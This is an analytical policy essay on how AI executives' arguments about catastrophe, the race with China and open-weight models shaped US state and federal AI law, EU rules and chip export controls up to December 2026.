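Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it asked everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. These arguments address why the executives spoke, but they don't help explain why Congress failed to act, because self-interested requests from rich companies can also succeed.

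### The oversight that resulted, and the harms it omits

By December 2026, developers of frontier models were subject to disclosure laws in some states, an informal federal review before major releases, and the promises in the accord. Companies wrote much of the content of the state laws, and one executive reportedly drafted the accord's promises. The federal review came more from officials' alarm about what new models could do. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the two labs were trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. The public record supports that view more strongly for the state laws and the accord than for the federal review.

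The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Biden's 2023 order opened with a much wider list, which included fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displacement of workers and damage to competition. Mascellino's summary of the accord mentions none of these. It also does not mention billionaires' power or threats to jobs and children, which Khanna and Murphy complained about.

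Critics of the catastrophe frame predicted that a debate about disaster would end in oversight of disaster alone, and it did. The executives' warnings only partly explain this outcome. Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of 2025, when Altman was talking about speed and Amodei was asking for little more than transparency and export controls. Federal policy had therefore dropped the wider list of harms well before the executives called for a slowdown. Their later warnings helped bring disaster risk back into federal policy, but the executives asked for little on the other harms.

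The accord now has deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

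## What became of the China and open-source arguments in law and policy

Arguments about China and open-weight models have had more success in American policy than warnings of catastrophe, mostly by weakening rules or keeping legislators from writing them. The China argument failed in 2025, when senators of both parties refused to suspend state AI laws to help the US compete with China. By December 2026 Congress was close to banning sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Supporters of the ban cited the race with China, which Nvidia's chief executive also cites as a reason to allow the sales.

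### Who first called it a race

The competition frame was common in Congress by 2019, before Anthropic existed or OpenAI had a commercial product. Imbrie and colleagues found the competition narrative 728 times in American news from 2020, about as often as their other three narratives combined. Articles with any of the four narratives mentioned Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg more than other technology chief executives, including Altman. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the idea of a contest became established in specialist foreign-policy publications between 2012 and 2015 and may then have spread to general readers.

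Technology executives also helped write the official version of the China argument. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, and senior people from Microsoft and Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The industry therefore helped shape the argument before 2023, but mostly through large, established companies.

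The heads of today's labs borrowed the frame and probably strengthened it by repeating it. They also used it to support new requests, such as relief from state laws and permission to train models on copyrighted work. Those requests are easier to trace than the frame.

### What the AI Action Plan took from OpenAI

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. OpenAI (2025) had sent the White House 15 pages of proposals that March, including one for preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. The table compares the proposals with the plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

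| Subject | OpenAI's request, March 2025 | The Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security, for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | Agencies should limit some AI funding to states whose rules may make it less effective |
| American models | Voluntary testing through a single "front door" to the government | Testing for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
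| Foreign models | Checks for "back doors or malign influence" | Checks for "malign foreign influence" and possible "backdoors" |
| Data centres | Exemptions from environmental review in special zones | New exemptions from environmental review |
| Chip exports | Three tiers of countries, with more countries in the top tier | Packages of American technology for allies, and checks on where chips are |
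| Copyright | Protection for training on copyrighted work | No provision |

The passages on foreign models are similar enough to look like copying. Both documents also list electricians and air-conditioning technicians among the workers AI will need. But the White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments, so other people could have suggested the same things. Just Security, a law and policy journal, names Anthropic, Google, several think tanks and a business association among the commenters. Fears of hidden access in Chinese technology also go back to the dispute over the telecoms company Huawei, which OpenAI cited as a precedent.

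OpenAI also borrowed from the government. It opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's January 2025 executive order on American dominance and later quoted Vice President Vance, so it would be hard for the company to claim the president's policy as its own idea.

OpenAI did worse when it asked for something the administration had not already signalled. It wanted to keep the three tiers of a Biden-era rule on chip exports, but the administration abandoned the rule in May. It also argued that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, but the plan left out copyright. On chips, the plan was closer to what Anthropic had asked for, recommending stronger enforcement and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

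The plan's main effect on oversight was to narrow it. It called on agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and on the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to review investigations begun under Biden. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. OpenAI had requested none of those deletions, so they seem to reflect the administration's own priorities.

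The plan did add one requirement meant to prevent catastrophe. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, making it harder to get the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The plan also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommended research on the problem. The government had organised its policy around the race but still took some extreme risks seriously, though it put the duties on laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

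### The attempts to override state laws

OpenAI began its case for preemption by counting 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by early March 2025. It argued that such laws would benefit China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The case for preemption has some merit, since a start-up with ten employees cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and threats to national security are a federal responsibility. However, OpenAI did not show that any state law had slowed an American lab, and its example, California's SB 1047, had never taken effect.

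That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters defended the clause at a hearing the day before, which Tech Policy Press transcribed. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, warned of ceding leadership to China, "which is close on our heels". John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January.

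The House clause went well beyond OpenAI's request, which was for protection from state rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that cooperated with the federal government. The clause would also have suspended state laws on election deepfakes and on software that denies people health care, housing or jobs. No lab executive testified at the hearing. The witnesses who favoured a moratorium or a single national framework came from the US Chamber of Commerce, the free-market think tank R Street Institute and the venture capital firm General Catalyst. R Street's Adam Thierer had proposed a moratorium in 2024. A broad business coalition did more to bring about the clause than any one lab did. Amodei publicly opposed it in June.

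On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and the clause's backers, including Cruz, then voted to drop it. Still, the argument about China had failed to keep enough Republicans behind the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, who had asked about country musicians at the 2023 hearing, led the effort to remove it. She wanted to keep state laws that protected children and performers until Congress could replace them.

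In late 2025, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. After that failed, Trump signed an executive order instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself preempt those laws because, as OpenAI had noted in its submission, preemption would require an act of Congress.

In 2026, two proposals offered federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* gives its main terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a stronger Senate draft in September.

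| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules offered in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | None | The Senate removed it |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure through federal funding | None | Signed, but cannot itself cancel a state law |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | Not enacted |
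| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |

In May 2025 Trahan called the ten-year ban an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", though she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. Obernolte said during that debate that nobody really wanted ten years and that the aim was to get everyone to negotiate. A year later Trahan backed a shorter, narrower ban that came with federal duties. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft from Trahan and Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

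So far preemption has blocked very little. The governors of California and New York both signed their states' laws on catastrophic risk after the Senate vote. Supporters of preemption have had to offer more over time, and their latest offer includes the power to stop a model release, which Amodei wants. The companies' complaint about fifty sets of rules is strongest when a federal rule would replace them. Critics such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who testified against the moratorium, objected to a proposal without such a rule.

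### Chip exports and two readings of one rivalry

Amodei and Huang both want the United States to beat China, but they disagree about whether to sell it chips. Amodei thinks Chinese labs cannot overtake American ones without American chips, and in January 2026 he compared selling them to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang thinks a ban would push Chinese customers towards Huawei and help it become a global competitor. In 2025 he called the existing controls a failure.

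Neither executive started the policy. The Biden administration imposed its main export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and the commission that Schmidt chaired had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. The executives could still influence how strict the controls would be and how long they would last.

For most of 2025 Huang did better. In April the administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision in July after Huang met Trump. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. That month congressional leaders also left out of the defence bill a measure Nvidia had lobbied against, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Huang's access to the president is a likely cause of these decisions,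 but so is Trump's wish for a trade deal with China, and the meetings are consistent with either explanation.

Congress, by contrast, moved to tighten export controls in 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that legislators had added three measures on exports to China to the next defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the best chips, the Chip Security Act would require ways of tracking where chips are, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Warren asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations when the president met Xi. *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that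 she and other Senate Democrats pressed the issue during Xi's visit in September.

Nvidia then lost its standing in Washington. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence, and news reports had said that chips sold to Megaspeed may have ended up in China. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the Senate Banking Committee, he said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

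The Commerce Department acted within days of the resignation. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule that restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and requires licences for five more countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

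On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him conceding that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said of any such route, "that door must be slammed shut". According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him.

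The same day, Scott agreed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The text would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. An expert interviewed for Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) expected Trump to sign because he wants the bill's military spending.

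This is nearly the policy Amodei had been asking for, but he deserves only a little of the credit. Legislators put the measures in the bill four months before the scandal, and members of both parties had distrusted China for years. The scandal removed the main obstacle, Nvidia's influence. The episode is also the clearest case in which the competition frame led to a new rule for an AI company instead of the removal of one. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) used the frame against the companies that rely on it, arguing that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

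Huang used the same framing at the hearing. He opened the policy argument in his statement by claiming that America "must win the global AI competition", and his first principle was that the world's AI should run on American technology. The argument has some force, because American chips give the United States leverage only over countries that depend on them. But a Chinese lab can train a model on American chips now and switch to domestic ones later.

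The progress of Chinese labs doesn't settle the dispute over export controls, because those labs may have had access to restricted chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is around a million chips, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. Kimi K3 matched the leading American systems in July 2026, and this could mean that the controls failed because Chinese engineers learned to manage without the best chips. It could also reflect access to the restricted ones. If the estimate is right, nobody has yet seen how Chinese labs would perform under controls that worked.

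### Open models in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento

The open-source argument first led to a large concession in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give regulators and customers technical documentation, but exempts developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

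Critics often credit this exemption to Mistral, a Paris lab that releases many of its models openly. Mistral had unusual access because Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and held shares in it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Judging by the dates, Mistral is more likely to have influenced that episode than the exemption. Committees of the European Parliament had voted to exempt open-source components in May 2023, a month after Mistral's founding, and software developers had campaigned for an exemption before that.

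The three governments lost on their main point, since the final Act imposes binding duties. The lobbying probably helped keep those duties light for models below the threshold. Mistral's argument was also partly about competition, with American companies as the rivals. In February 2024, shortly before Parliament's final vote, Mistral released its best model without the weights and announced an investment from Microsoft. This weakened Mistral's claim to speak for open models, though it doesn't refute the case for them.

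In his 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study whether open weights needed restrictions. The department's July 2024 report recommended none for the time being. It considered marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines or textbooks, and found too little evidence to justify limits. The report recommended that the government collect more evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

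Zuckerberg's public letter in favour of open models came out a week before the report and four months after the department stopped taking comments, so it is unlikely to have shaped the report. Meta and many others had made similar arguments during the comment period. The AI newsletter Interconnects described the report as far more positive about open models than earlier Biden policy, but with much less power to set the agenda. The report put off a decision on restrictions. Its reasoning was sound as far as it went, but a government that waits for proof that an open model is dangerous cannot recall the model once it has the proof.

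The open-source argument changed California's SB 1047 more than any other binding text. An early version required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, which is impossible once other people have copied it. Opponents argued that the bill would in effect ban large open models. They included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, several academics, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. State legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They also moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model.

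Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost, when a small model used for something risky could be as dangerous. The open-source argument had narrowed the bill, but Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, so it is less certain that the argument also led to it. OpenAI, whose objections had little to do with open models, wanted federal rules and warned that engineers would leave California. Executives were divided, with Musk supporting the bill and Anthropic writing that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

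California enacted a weaker law a year later. That law, SB 53, has no exemption for open models, but it mostly requires disclosure, which an open developer can manage as easily as a closed one. The executives who opposed SB 1047 could fairly say they had helped California reach a rule that people could follow. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that SB 53 dropped the duties meant to prevent harm.

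### DeepSeek and the merging of the two arguments

Until 2025, China was a reason to be wary of open models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models. In a letter that July, Zuckerberg had tried to answer this worry by arguing that closing American models would not keep them from China and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage, but few legislators had taken up his argument.

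On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. Chinese labs were now giving capable models away. If developers around the world built their products on those models, American limits on open models would seem to help China rather than hinder it.

Tech Policy Press' transcript of a House hearing on DeepSeek that April shows how quickly legislators adopted this view. Obernolte, the chair, said that falling behind China in open-weight models would risk handing over leadership in the world's AI infrastructure. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, feared that DeepSeek would become the foundation for applications that spread the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Thierer, a witness, compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The four witnesses were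 three think-tank researchers and a professor. No lab executive testified, though the members could have encountered Zuckerberg's argument elsewhere.

DeepSeek changed the executives' positions as well. Within two weeks of R1's release, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In its March submission, the company called the choice between open and closed a false one and treated available open models as an American advantage abroad. That August it released its own open-weight models. R1 moved executives and legislators in the same direction at about the same time, so both groups could have shifted without either persuading the other.

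By July the merged argument was federal policy. The Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" and said such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to release a model. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) noted that some officials worried about China benefiting from shared American knowledge. VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* described the plan's support for open models as "a key strategy to winning the AI race against China".

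Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China. The bill, which might have made downloading the model a crime, did not advance. When officials considered banning Chinese open models in the summer of 2026, hundreds of companies defended open weights in general, and even Amodei opposed a ban. Huang was still defending open models in December, when he told senators they were important to "America's freedom to innovate".

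The combined China and open-source argument has kept Congress from limiting the release of open-weight models, and hardly any legislators have had to vote on the question. It is a reasonable argument for building good American open models and paying for the computers that researchers need, but a weaker one against testing models before release. A model released a few weeks later, after passing a test for whether it helps people make biological weapons, would be just as attractive to a developer in Nairobi or Jakarta. The argument also conflicts with American export policy on chips, because the government tries to keep advanced chips out of China while encouraging companies to publish models that Chinese labs can download for free.
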